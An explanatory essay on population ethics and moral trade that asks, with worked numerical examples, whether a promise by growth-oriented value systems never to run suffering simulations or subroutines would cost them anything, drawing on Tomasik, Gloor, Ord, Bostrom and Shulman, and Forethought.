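# Would a ban on suffering computations be a real concession by growth-oriented value systems?

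## What would be banned, who would bargain, and what counts as a concession

Some people who think about the very long-term future want civilization to grow, settle other star systems and fill them with flourishing lives. Others think preventing suffering matters more than adding good lives, and worry that a civilization of that size could contain far more misery than Earth ever has. Much of that misery might occur inside computers, since an advanced civilization could simulate people and animals in enough detail for the simulations to have experiences.

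One proposed compromise has the supporters of growth promise never to run computations that suffer. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes this kind of deal from the perspective of someone who wants to reduce suffering. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonization, but is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against future suffering. However, most people who want a flourishing future already think suffering is bad. If they would have avoided these computations anyway, their promise gives the other side very little.

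### The two families of views

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last updated in 2021, Lukas Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. A view is downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends work that makes bad things less likely. It is upside-focused if it places great importance on very good futures, such as a utopia with vast numbers of well-off inhabitants. In this report, a growth-oriented view is an upside-focused view that gives great weight to creating a large, flourishing future. A suffering-focused view prioritizes preventing suffering over creating good things. Gloor's downside-focused class is a little wider, since it also includes people whose chief concern is some other bad, such as inequality.

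These labels describe priorities, which depend on forecasts as well as values. A person may be growth-oriented because they expect creating good things to be easier than preventing bad ones, even if they don't think it matters more. With a gloomier forecast, the same person could prioritize preventing bad things.

Gloor illustrates the practical side with two imagined futures, each with a 10 percent chance. In one, life continues as it is now, confined to Earth, with poverty, disease and factory farms. In the other, space colonization goes badly wrong and produces suffering on a cosmic scale and little happiness. Turning all the Earthbound futures into paradise would prevent much less suffering than cutting the chance of the cosmic disaster by one percentage point. Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering will therefore work to prevent the disaster, though they would welcome the paradise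 too.

Many growth-oriented people also care about suffering and would agree that a future of mostly hellish lives is worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) considers classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering symmetrically. Other things equal, they would prefer many happy lives and no suffering, but they might accept astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if an even larger amount of happiness were impossible otherwise. The disagreement is over how readily to create a future that has suffering in it, such as a near-paradise in which 1 percent of lives are constant misery.

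In a general introduction to suffering-focused views, Knutsson and Vinding write that the category has no sharp boundary and that these views are usually concerned with severe suffering rather than discomfort. Some adherents think reducing suffering is our only obligation. Others think happiness also has value but give it lower priority. Knutsson and Vinding also cite Ohlsson, who in 1979 proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people with acceptable lives if someone else must suffer unbearably for it.

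*The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) illustrates one intuition behind suffering-focused views with a thought experiment. A traveller can either go to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or go to a planet where a thousand beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would choose to help the thousand. But most people with suffering-focused views are pluralists, who think other things matter too. They may like much of what the growth-oriented side wants to build, which makes a bargain easier to imagine.

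### Suffering computations and painless substitutes

A suffering computation is any computation that includes an experience that is bad for whoever has it. The sufferer could be a simulated person. An AI system may model a particular human to predict what they will do, and Arbital's *Mindcrime* raises the possibility that the best predictive model would be detailed enough to be a person itself. If the human is in anguish, the model may be too.

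Simulated animals could suffer as well. Tomasik imagines a conflict between people who want to preserve ecosystems exactly as they are and people who want to reduce wild animals' suffering. A virtual-reality copy of Earth's wildlife might satisfy some of the preservationists. In a fully faithful copy, an antelope would feel a lion's bite. Tomasik suggests some people might be content with a version that skips the suffering computations in the virtual animals' brains.

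The sufferer could also be one part of a larger program, suffering while it does useful work. Such a part is called a suffering subroutine. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) gives the example of an AI that studies string theory by splitting the work among many internal research teams, which compete for computing power by producing good findings. The teams might be enough like agents to deserve moral concern. A discovery might bring a team either a pulse of pleasure or temporary relief from an ongoing discomfort, and either design could drive roughly the same research.

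In all these cases, the same machines could run something else. The painless substitute is the best suffering-free use of the same resources. Often it will be a close imitation of the original, like the edited wildlife or the research teams that run on pleasure. Where no good imitation exists, it may be a different activity.

A ban on suffering computations would still allow stories about suffering. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They would let well-off digital actors play characters in pain, as human actors do, and would accept systems that mimic suffering but have no consciousness. They also warn that a digital actor might play a character by running an internal model of it, and that this model could suffer while the actor remained comfortable.

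The question assumes that computations can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman think they can, because they hold that consciousness depends on the structure of the processing and does not require biological neurons. They conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Others, including the philosopher John Searle, reject this, and Gloor calls the matter difficult and controversial. This report assumes for the sake of argument that Bostrom and Shulman are right. If they are wrong, the ban forbids nothing, and neither side gains or loses by it.

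### Moral trade, promises and concessions

Moral trade is an exchange between parties with different moral views that makes the world better according to each party's view. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, and he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. Without either changing their moral views, they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will donate 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. In return for a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor. Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to such causes, roughly doubles her own effect on animal suffering for a modest extra sum.

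Each side judges the deal against what would happen without it, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Neither has a reason to accept anything worse.

Tomasik applies the same idea to suffering subroutines, which he compares to pollution. Many factions might want to run useful computations that happen to suffer. People who want to prevent this suffering could offer to give up their chance of controlling some stars and planets if those factions switched to painless algorithms that take slightly more resources to run. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) expresses a similar hope that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority that does care could bargain for it, so long as improving it requires little sacrifice from everyone else.

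Such bargains work only if the people being compensated would otherwise have run the painful version. Suppose Paul had already decided to give up meat next month. He would sincerely make and keep his promise to Victoria, but she would gain at most a few extra weeks without him eating meat. A concession is a promise to do something that the promiser would not have done anyway and that is a loss by their own values, so Paul's promise is hardly a concession. Jeff Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust*, has the same worry about someone offering a charitable donation in exchange for a favour, since the donor may have already planned to give that money.

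Ord also calls what Victoria needs here "counterfactual trust", and considers the need for it a serious obstacle to moral trade. Even Paul may not know what he would have done in a few years' time. A court can punish him under contract law for eating meat, but it can't establish what he would have eaten if he and Victoria had never spoken. The problem is worse for longer agreements, because predictions about what someone would otherwise have done become less reliable over time.

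The problem barely arises at a greengrocer's, where no customer expects free vegetables, but Ord observes that it can be severe between friends, because they already want good things for each other. On suffering, the growth-oriented and suffering-focused sides are more like friends than like a shopkeeper and a customer. A ban meant to last as long as civilization is also about as long an agreement as anyone could propose.

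### What the ban costs the side that promises it

Whether a promise is a concession can be worked out from three quantities, defined here for one suffering computation and its painless substitute. Let L be what the growth-oriented side loses by switching to the substitute, ignoring the suffering itself. Let S be the amount of suffering the switch avoids. Let w be that side's suffering weight, the number of units of good it demands to make up for one unit of suffering.

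By its own values, then, the growth-oriented side gives up L when it switches and gains wS. If L is larger than wS, it would have run the painful version, and a ban costs it the difference. If L is no larger than wS, it had no reason to prefer the painful version in the first place, and a ban costs it nothing. In symbols:

cost of the ban = L − wS if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Take two invented cases, both with w = 1. In the first, simulated people suffer to amuse an audience. Well-off digital actors could put on almost the same show, so the loss from switching is small, say L = 1, while the suffering avoided is S = 10. L − wS is then −9, and the growth-oriented side loses nothing from a ban. In the second, the growth-oriented side values a simulation for its faithfulness, and a painless version would lose most of that value. Here L = 12 and S = 10, so the growth-oriented side regrets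 the suffering but would still run the simulation, and it loses 2 units if a ban stops it.

Of the two computations, only the prized simulation would run without an agreement, so giving it up is the only real concession the growth-oriented side can make. The absence of the cruel spectacle is already part of the suffering-focused side's fallback, so that side has no reason to offer anything for it. Dropping the prized simulation would prevent 10 units of suffering, and the growth-oriented side will want compensation worth at least 2 of its own units. If the suffering-focused side is willing to offer more than that, there is a gain that methods such as Nash bargaining can divide.

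The loss from a general ban is the sum of the losses in the separate cases. Across the two examples, the growth-oriented side loses 2, all of it on the simulation, because it would have skipped the spectacle anyway. For the same reason, it can't set the suffering avoided in the spectacle against that loss. Adding the two examples together hides this, because the total suffering avoided is 20 and the total loss from switching is only 13, which makes the ban look good for everyone.

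The size of the concession depends on w, the weight given to suffering. At a weight of 1.2, the suffering in the prized simulation cancels its benefit of 12 (1.2 × 10 = 12), so giving it up is no concession. At a weight of 0.5, the value lost by giving it up rises to 7. The less weight the growth-oriented side gives to suffering, the more it gives up by accepting a ban. Growth-oriented views can also have weights well above 1. Gloor estimates that a view is clearly downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as something like 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating optimized happiness. Someone could therefore want a vast civilization and still refuse to run the prized simulation without being asked.

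The test also depends on the assumption that the growth-oriented side would act on its own values without a ban. A careless or divided civilization might stage the cruel spectacle regardless of its values.

The 2 units that the prized simulation is worth are units on the growth-oriented side's own scale. If that side's values for L and S were multiplied by 100, the loss would be 200 units, but it would make all the same choices. Gloor warns that there seems to be no uniquely correct way to measure happiness and suffering, so anyone who claims that one matters some number of times more than the other has to specify what is being compared. Better instruments would not settle such a claim. Tomasik (2015) argues in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that even if some minds could feel pleasures as strong as the strongest pains, those pleasures would not necessarily have equal moral weight.

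The suffering-focused side measures value on its own scale, and there is no way to convert between the two sides' units. Subtracting the other side's loss of 2 from the 10 units of suffering avoided therefore doesn't show that the trade makes the world 8 units better. Ord's account of moral trade doesn't need this calculation, because it assumes no meaningful zero point or scale. Each side only has to compare the deal with its own fallback, and what one side gives the other can be anything both know how to hand over, such as Tomasik's stars and planets.

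## The case that growth-oriented views already oppose suffering computations

The growth-oriented side gives up nothing by accepting a ban if L, its loss from switching to a painless substitute, is no larger than wS, the weighted suffering that the switch avoids. Anyone who thinks the concession is empty therefore has to show that growth-oriented views give suffering some real weight, and that painless substitutes are usually about as good as the originals, or better. The first claim is easy to defend for most of these views.

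### How each view treats simulated suffering

Classical utilitarians add up all the pleasure in the world and subtract all the pain. Only experiences enter the sum, so it makes no difference whether a pain occurs in a brain or in a computer. People can reach the same conclusion without being utilitarians. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

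On objective-list theories, how good a life is depends on more than how it feels. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, gives knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty as examples of other goods. Conscious experience still matters on these theories, so agony makes a life worse. A simulated person may also lack some of the other goods, for instance if they are badly wrong about what kind of world they live in. But some goods, such as achievement, may be hard to have without any pain, so an objective-list theorist has more to weigh against suffering than a utilitarian who cares only about experiences.

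On preference views, a life goes well when people get what they want. Someone in agony nearly always wants it to stop, so these views normally count the agony as bad. They are harder to apply to a mind designed to want whatever happens to it. *No Easy Eutopia* warns that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. A programmer could presumably also design a simulated miner who aches all day and is glad of it. A preference theorist might see nothing wrong with this, while someone who judges lives by how they feel would call the miner a suffering computation. Both could agree to the ban but disagree about whether it covers the miner.

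Defenders of rights instead object that it is wrong to create someone who suffers, without their consent, for other people's benefit, and that happiness elsewhere doesn't make up for it. They would refuse to run the painful version however large L was. Many would also want to prohibit more than the ban does. *Digital Minds* warns that people might deceive, coerce, copy and destroy digital minds as if they were characters in a computer game, which could be a moral catastrophe even without any suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* raises the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. But a subroutine that can feel pain might still be too simple to have rights, in which case a rights-based objection wouldn't protect it.

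Most people have no theory of wellbeing, but they may have a rough picture of a good future. *No Easy Eutopia* sketches one and calls it common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, live on Earth or beyond it and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and there is minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. This is close to the ban, though it allows some suffering. But the sketch is Forethought's own and doesn't show what most people would say.

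Some growth-oriented people have a less obvious reason to avoid suffering. They think the value of good things levels off, so that the billionth happy planet adds less than the first. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a version of this view in which good and bad things are totaled separately and the value of each total levels off. Suppose a civilization settles all 10²² stars within its reach, and a happy society around one star would be worth half the maximum. If one of those star systems is full of misery, and bad things work the same way as good ones, that misery is half as bad as misery can get and cancels about half the value of everything else. Adding another billion happy planets would make almost no difference, but getting rid of the miserable star system would roughly double the value of the future.

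This result depends on keeping the totals of good and bad separate. Let x units of good be worth x/(x + 1), which levels off at 1, and let x units of bad be worth the same amount with a minus sign. Suppose a mixed future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a painless future has 5 units of good and no bad. With separate totals, the mixed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the painless future is worth 5/6, or about 0.83. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the mixed future has 9 units of good left, so it is worth 0.9, more than the painless future. Forethought finds separate totals more natural. A growth-oriented person who agrees would give up a great deal of good to keep suffering out of the future.

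### Views that may not object

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor mentions some unusual growth-oriented views that put overriding weight on the continued existence of conscious life, largely regardless of how it feels. For someone with such a view, w is close to zero. But L is usually close to zero too, because a painless mind is just as conscious as a painful one. This person has no particular wish to run painful minds or strong reason to avoid them, and would probably run whichever kind used slightly fewer resources. They could therefore prevent a lot of suffering by promising not to run painful minds, while giving up almost nothing.

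Tomasik includes complexity maximizers among the groups that might want a share of the cosmos, which they would like to fill with a mixture of interesting digital and physical patterns. Pain isn't bad by that standard. Whether they would lose anything by avoiding it depends on whether painless patterns can be just as interesting, which is hard to say without knowing what they mean by complexity.

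People who prize life in its natural form are a clearer exception. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks that respecting nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". Someone who wanted to spread that kind of nature to other planets, or into computers, would be growth-oriented and wouldn't share the aversion. But many lovers of wild nature don't want to spread it. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that on some environmentalist views, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe.

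Someone could also think that creating happiness matters more than reducing suffering, though Gloor presumes that very few people do. Such people would still count suffering as bad, but with a weight below 1.

### The opportunity-cost argument

Someone can think suffering is bad and still be willing to create it. Many parents have children knowing that every life includes some pain, and a growth-oriented civilization might similarly run a simulation because it contains more happiness than suffering. The opportunity-cost argument is meant to show that a civilization trying to maximize flourishing wouldn't run such a simulation.

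Suppose a block of computing hardware can run a simulated society that produces 60 units of happiness and 20 units of suffering. To a classical utilitarian, the society is worth 40 units, so running it is better than leaving the hardware idle. But the same hardware could run a similar society without the suffering and use the freed computing power to support more happiness, for a total of, say, 80 units. A maximizer will choose the society without suffering because it is worth 40 units more.

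In the notation of the earlier test, L is 60 − 80 = −20 and S is 20. With w = 1, L − wS is −40, so a ban requires no sacrifice. The same is true with w = 0, because L is negative. Even someone who didn't care about suffering would choose the painless society for its extra happiness.

The best use of the hardware might be to produce pleasure directly, rather than to run a society of any kind. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient* (2012), a post on Carl Shulman's blog Reflective Disequilibrium, describes computing hardware optimized to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Shulman calls this hedonium, and the equivalent for pain dolorium. Hardware optimized for other purposes would probably matter orders of magnitude less to a utilitarian. If the same block of hardware could produce 1,000 units of happiness as hedonium, running the painful society would forfeit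 960 units. David Pearce makes an early version of this argument on HedWeb, as an objection to replaying history in simulations.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also expect that mass-produced digital minds could gain vast collective benefits. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a more general reason to think the best option would be far better than the rest. If value is proportional to resources, some arrangement must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. That arrangement could be a planet with a history lasting a whole epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought expects a small fraction of arrangements to be much better than all the others. As partial support, the essay cites a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience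 was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about minds nobody has built. Still, with so many possible arrangements, it would be surprising if the best one included serious suffering.

Bliss might take more resources to produce than suffering. In the comments on Shulman's post, Gwern points out that stimulating a few nerves can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman replies that evolution wired animals this way because it helped them survive, and that designers of artificial minds needn't copy the wiring. By default, Shulman expects hedonium and dolorium to be equally efficient. The opportunity-cost argument doesn't depend on this, since a maximizer has no use for dolorium. It requires only a painless alternative worth at least as much as the painful society's 40 units.

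That assumption is reasonable when people run a simulation for the sake of the experiences in it, but less safe when the suffering serves a function in a larger program. Reflective Disequilibrium explicitly considers minds whose pleasure is set to the maximum and which have no task to perform. The rest of a program may depend on the results of a suffering subroutine, and hedonium would not produce those results.

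The argument also concerns what a maximizer would run, not what they would try to prevent. Shulman concludes that the future looks good to a classical utilitarian who expects moderately more hedonium than dolorium. This utilitarian would never make dolorium, but they might not put much effort into stopping others from making it.

### If variety has value

The opportunity-cost argument assumes that every additional instance of the best experience is worth as much as the first. Some people find this hard to accept because they think a universe filled with repetitions of one perfect moment would lack most of what makes a future good.

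Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, turns this thought into a theory. It sorts experiences into types by qualities such as mood and what they are about. A happy experience adds to the totals for its own type and similar types. As each total grows, its value levels off, so near-copies eventually add very little. Unhappy experiences have their own totals, and the value of the world is the value of the good totals minus the badness of the bad ones.

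A toy version in the draft uses the same x/(x + 1) curve as above. Suppose, ignoring the effect on similar types, that the world already contains 99 units of the best kind of bliss, which are worth 0.99. Adding 10 more units raises this to about 0.991. Now suppose a simulated life would contain 3 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, both of types that don't exist yet. The happiness adds 0.75 and the suffering subtracts 0.5, so the new life adds 0.25, hundreds of times more than the extra bliss would. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, says we will face choices of roughly this kind, between a novel life that is good on balance and a better one that isn't novel.

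So a person who values variety might choose a simulation with some suffering in it over more hedonium. They would still prefer the new kind of happiness without the suffering, because that would add 0.75 instead of 0.25. The painful version is their best option only if the new happiness can't exist without the pain and they have no better painless novelties left to try. They might not run out for a very long time, since MacAskill guesses that getting close to the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Near-copies also keep almost their full value until there are a great many, so a merely large civilization would have little reason to depart from the simple utilitarian sum.

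The theory does not count variety in suffering as a good. In its default version, a world with many different tortures is worse than one with the same amount of a single torture. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that this is right, and suggests a variant in which the variety of tortures makes no difference.

If the theory counts whole lives instead of experiences, the unit of suffering is first subtracted from the 3 units of happiness, and the remaining 2 units are worth about 0.67. The painless version might also belong to a different type, which would make it a poor substitute. For example, someone could think that the world would be poorer without any lives of exile and return, and a life without the pain of exile isn't one of those. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, partly because counting lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones,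 even when the people with ordinary lives are worse off and would benefit more.

The theory should also worry the suffering-focused side. If the badness of suffering levels off, adding 10 units of some torment to a world that already contains 99 makes it worse by only about 0.001. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. In such a world, a growth-oriented person might create a lot more of the same torment for a small benefit, so a ban would be a real concession. The problem disappears if suffering keeps its full weight however much of it there is. But because the value of good things still has a ceiling, enough suffering would then outweigh any amount of happiness, making the view extremely negative-leaning in some worlds. MacAskill considers the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the theory, and doesn't claim that anyone should accept the theory outright.

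### The common-ground literature

Several writers with suffering-focused views argue that growth-oriented views already agree with them about cases like this. Gloor imagines a future that is utopian in many respects, except that part of the population suffers because of some problem X. Gloor claims that virtually all value systems favor solving X in a highly targeted way that leaves the good parts alone. Only the few that focus strongly or exclusively on reducing bad things would count a solution as good overall if it also prevented all the happiness. A ban that allows painless substitutes is a targeted solution in Gloor's sense.

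*Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) lists priorities that almost everyone who focuses on the long-term future could share, whether they mainly want to reduce suffering or to create a flourishing civilization. One is spreading the idea that the wellbeing of all sentient beings matters, including animals and possibly nonbiological beings. Baumann does not claim to speak for everyone, and notes that people disagree about whether nonbiological beings will be sentient. Another priority is compromise, which advanced technology could make easier. For example, cultured meat would let people avoid animal suffering without changing what they eat. A simulation with the pain taken out would be a painless substitute in the same sense.

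The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's essay, later published Ajantaival's *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025). S-risks are risks of vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. Ajantaival compares the future to a lottery in which some outcomes are terrible. People disagree about whether to buy more tickets, meaning whether to make civilization more likely to survive. But they can agree that it's good to make the terrible outcomes rarer among the tickets they already have, as long as nobody does this by causing extinction.

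These writers want the two sides to cooperate, so they have a reason to emphasize agreement, but some growth-oriented work supports them. *No Easy Eutopia* lists a wrong tradeoff between happiness and suffering among the mistakes that could make the future much less valuable. It gives the example of decision-makers who let some suffering persist out of respect for autonomy.

Ajantaival says that virtually all views can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable "if all else is equal". For a suffering computation, that means L is zero. Ajantaival acknowledges tradeoffs with other aims and warns against either overstating or understating the agreement.

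## The case that a ban would cost growth-oriented views something

The agreement Ajantaival describes depends on all else being equal, and often it won't be. Nearly everyone thinks road deaths are bad, but very few would support a speed limit of 10 miles per hour to prevent them. Someone can likewise count suffering as bad and still be willing to run a painful computation if the painless version uses too many resources, and a ban would remove that option.

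This attitude requires only that suffering has a finite weight and that, for some computation, the loss from switching to a painless substitute (L) is larger than the weighted suffering avoided (wS). Someone can hold it without being callous or doubting that digital minds can suffer.

### A paradise with 1 percent of lives in misery

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor ranks several imagined futures from worst to best. A cosmic disaster is at the bad end, an enormous paradise without any suffering is at the good end, and life on Earth continuing as it is today falls somewhere in between.

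Gloor then considers a "flawed paradise", mostly filled with happy lives but with about 1 percent in constant misery. On growth-oriented views, it is almost as good as the flawless paradise. On weakly suffering-focused views, it is about as good as life continuing as it is today. On strongly suffering-focused views, it falls well toward the bad end of the scale.

Gloor's line is only a sketch, but simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose 100 lives represent the whole population, with 1 unit of good in each happy life and 1 unit of suffering in each miserable one. If a unit of suffering has weight w, the flawless paradise is worth 100 and the flawed one 99 − w. The flawed paradise is worth 98 when w = 1, barely less than the flawless one, and 89 when w = 10. When w = 100, it is worth −1, slightly worse than an empty universe, and when w = 1,000, it is worth −901.

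The last two weights are Gloor's rough figures for a clearly downside-focused view. Gloor thinks it is less clear what a view recommends at lower weights. A person could weigh suffering several times more heavily than happiness, which is far below a weight of 100, and still consider the flawed paradise well worth creating.

Now suppose the only way to get rid of the misery is to build a smaller paradise, with 90 happy lives and no miserable ones. Two growth-oriented people who both count misery as bad could disagree about whether to do this. Someone with w = 1 would keep the flawed paradise, because 98 is more than 90, and would lose 8 units under a ban. Someone with w = 10 would prefer the smaller paradise, by 90 to 89, and would lose nothing under a ban.

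Forethought calls a future near-best if it achieves more than 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, with extinction set at zero. Someone with w = 1 who adds good and bad together would therefore call the flawed paradise near-best. Forethought's warning about the wrong tradeoff between happiness and suffering applies only if suffering should weigh extremely heavily. But people who total good and bad separately, and think the value of each levels off, would judge the flawed paradise much more harshly.

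Gloor thinks the comparison that matters most for the distant future is between the best possible happiness and the worst possible suffering, and presumably nobody has experienced either. Many people feel that suffering is much stronger than happiness within the limits of human biology. Some give an evolutionary explanation, like Shulman's, and expect the imbalance to shrink in minds that engineers design from scratch. Others think happiness will always lack the moral urgency of extreme suffering, however good it gets. Growth-oriented people who accept the evolutionary explanation have a reason to give suffering a weight closer to 1, which would make a ban more likely to be a real concession for them.

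### Tomasik's offer

The idea of trading space colonization for safeguards comes from essays by Tomasik, who expects colonization to go badly. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) gives a probability of about 70 percent that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate ignores happiness and any effects of compromise.

But Tomasik thinks trying to stop space colonization is nearly hopeless. Someone will probably go on developing the technology, and whoever does will end up with most of the world's power. He argues that people who want to reduce suffering should therefore let others colonize space if they give more weight to future suffering. This trades a tiny chance of getting everything they want for a better chance of getting an appreciable part of it. For example, they could negotiate for colonizers not to spread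 wildlife or create suffering simulations or subroutines. Tomasik resisted this cooperative approach at first, and credits Carl Shulman with the argument for it.

Promising to give suffering more weight is milder than a ban. It means acting as if w were higher than it is. Someone whose real w is 1 but who promised to act as if it were 2 would switch to a painless substitute whenever L was less than 2S, and would lose by switching whenever L was between S and 2S. A ban on all suffering computations would require them to act as if w were infinite.

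Tomasik also writes that everyone cares about preventing future suffering. This need not make the offer pointless, because people who share that concern can still disagree about how much to give up for it. Tomasik imagines a discovery that some routine physical processes involve suffering, along with a way to re-engineer them. On Tomasik's account, most people would support doing so if it came "without a big sacrifice to happiness or other values", so their support might depend on how big the sacrifice was.

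In his later essay on compromise, Tomasik compares suffering subroutines to pollution, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that a factory and its neighbours can settle a dispute over smoke by bargaining, provided that bargaining is cheap. Suppose the smoke is legal and does the neighbours $20,000 of harm, and cleaner equipment would cost the factory $5,000. If the neighbours pay the factory any sum between $5,000 and $20,000 to install the cleaner equipment, both sides gain.

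In Tomasik's version, the neighbours are negative utilitarians, who aim only to reduce suffering, and they offer stars and planets in exchange. They can offer a lot because they don't want to fill the cosmos with anything. They want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts.

A growth-oriented faction is more like a factory owner who lives next to the chimney and breathes the same smoke. If the smoke does the owner $3,000 of harm, the net cost of the cleaner equipment to the owner is only $2,000, and the neighbours can get it installed by paying anything above that. If the smoke does the owner $6,000 of harm, the owner will install the equipment without any payment. The wS in L − wS corresponds to the harm the smoke does to the owner.

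### What a painless subroutine might cost

Tomasik's worry about usefulness is clearest for subroutines. Reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward and punishment, might be very good at some tasks that an advanced AI has to perform on a massive scale. They might also resemble the pain programs in human brains closely enough to suffer. The opportunity-cost argument has little force here, since the AI would still have to do those tasks.

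Suppose a painful algorithm needs 100 units of computing to finish a job and causes 15 units of suffering, so S = 15. A painless algorithm needs 120 units to finish the same job. The extra 20 units could have supported 20 units of flourishing elsewhere, so L = 20.

A growth-oriented person with w = 1 loses 20 units by switching and gains 15 from the suffering avoided, so a ban leaves them 5 units worse off. With w = 2, the suffering avoided is worth 30 units to them, so they would switch without a ban. The threshold is w = 20/15, or about 1.3. Someone on the other side with a suffering weight of 100 would value the same reduction in suffering at 1,500 units.

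If the suffering-focused side would otherwise have used its own computing to create good things at the same rate, it would hand over up to 1,500 units. The growth-oriented side would accept anything over 5. Forethought observes that the best moral bargains arise when one party cares far more about an outcome than the other does. It also calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. The painless algorithm fits this description well, since the growth-oriented side still gets its job done and the other side gets a future without that suffering.

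Many growth-oriented people would care about even five units on a job of this size, because they think twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, however many there are already. Forethought estimates that civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies. If 1 percent of all computing went on painful jobs like this one, the painless versions would use an extra 0.2 percent of the total, which is as much as 40 million galaxies could supply. With w = 1, the suffering avoided makes up for three-quarters of that loss, leaving a loss equivalent to 10 million galaxies. Someone who thinks the value of good things levels off would give that loss little weight.

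So far the example assumes that everyone knows the algorithm suffers. Gloor writes more cautiously of "potentially sentient" subroutines. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the painful algorithm has any experiences. The expected suffering falls from 15 units to 1.5, while the painless algorithm still takes 20 more units to run. The person with w = 2, who would have switched voluntarily, now gains 3 units by switching and loses 20, so a ban that covered such doubtful cases would leave them 17 units worse off. If the 10 percent estimate is right, only one in ten of the algorithms it ruled out would really suffer. For the person with w = 100, the benefit falls to 150 units, still far more than the first person's loss of 17.

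This makes the concession more common than it first appears. A growth-oriented person might refuse to run any program they knew was in pain, but still be reluctant to give up every useful program that might be in pain.

### A ban with exceptions

Tomasik gives an example in which the two sides settle for less than a full ban. A robotics company trains its robots with a learning algorithm that is extremely effective but makes them suffer. Robot-welfare campaigners want the algorithm banned. The legislature instead lets the company use it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company then uses far fewer suffering robots but can still use them where they matter most. Tomasik compares this to disputes over animal testing.

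The company presumably wants the algorithm for profit, so its resistance is weak evidence about growth-oriented values. But the same compromise could appeal to someone who wants a flourishing future and cares about the robots. Suppose there are 100 training jobs, each causing 15 units of suffering. For 80 of them, a painless method costs 20 units more, as before. For the other 20, no painless method works nearly as well, and switching would cost 2,000 units per job.

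With w = 1, a complete ban costs 5 units on each of the 80 easy jobs and 1,985 on each of the 20 hard ones, for a total of 40,100. A committee that approved only the hard jobs would reduce the cost to 400 and still prevent 80 percent of the suffering.

With w = 100, the two sides could not agree to stop the hard jobs too. Those jobs cause 300 units of suffering in total, and the suffering-focused side would give up at most 30,000 units of good to prevent it, while the growth-oriented side would want at least 39,700. With w = 1,000, the suffering-focused side would be willing to give up 300,000 units, so a complete ban would be possible if it had enough to offer.

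Gloor expects a similar pattern from advanced AI. An AI whose goals included no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit. A "compassionate" AI, whose goals did include such concern, would accept substantial tradeoffs to reduce suffering. But Gloor thinks even this AI might run simulations of history or use subroutines that could be sentient. It might run fewer simulations or make them slightly less detailed, and it might design robots that were slightly less efficient but happy most of the time.

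This is a conjecture about how such an AI would act, and Gloor doesn't work out how much suffering would remain. Still, Gloor is writing about the priorities of people who want to prevent suffering, and describes the outcome they should hope for from an AI that shares some of their concern. A ban would also stop the simulations and subroutines that the compassionate AI judged to be worth the suffering involved.

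Gloor also lists developments that would make a very good future seem more likely. One is a major jurisdiction outlawing or tightly regulating certain AI algorithms for fear of needlessly creating sentient minds. Gloor evidently doesn't take such a law for granted, and even this law is aimed at minds created needlessly. A full ban would also apply to suffering computations that are useful.

### How wide is the band?

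A ban is therefore worth trading for only when L, the loss from using the painless substitute, falls within a certain range. If L is small enough, the growth-oriented side will use the substitute anyway. If L is too large, the suffering-focused side can't offer enough to make up for it. With suffering weights of 1 and 100 and a job that causes 15 units of suffering, the range runs from L = 15 to L = 1,515. The upper limit is the 15 units that the growth-oriented side gains by avoiding the suffering, plus the 1,500 that the other side would offer.

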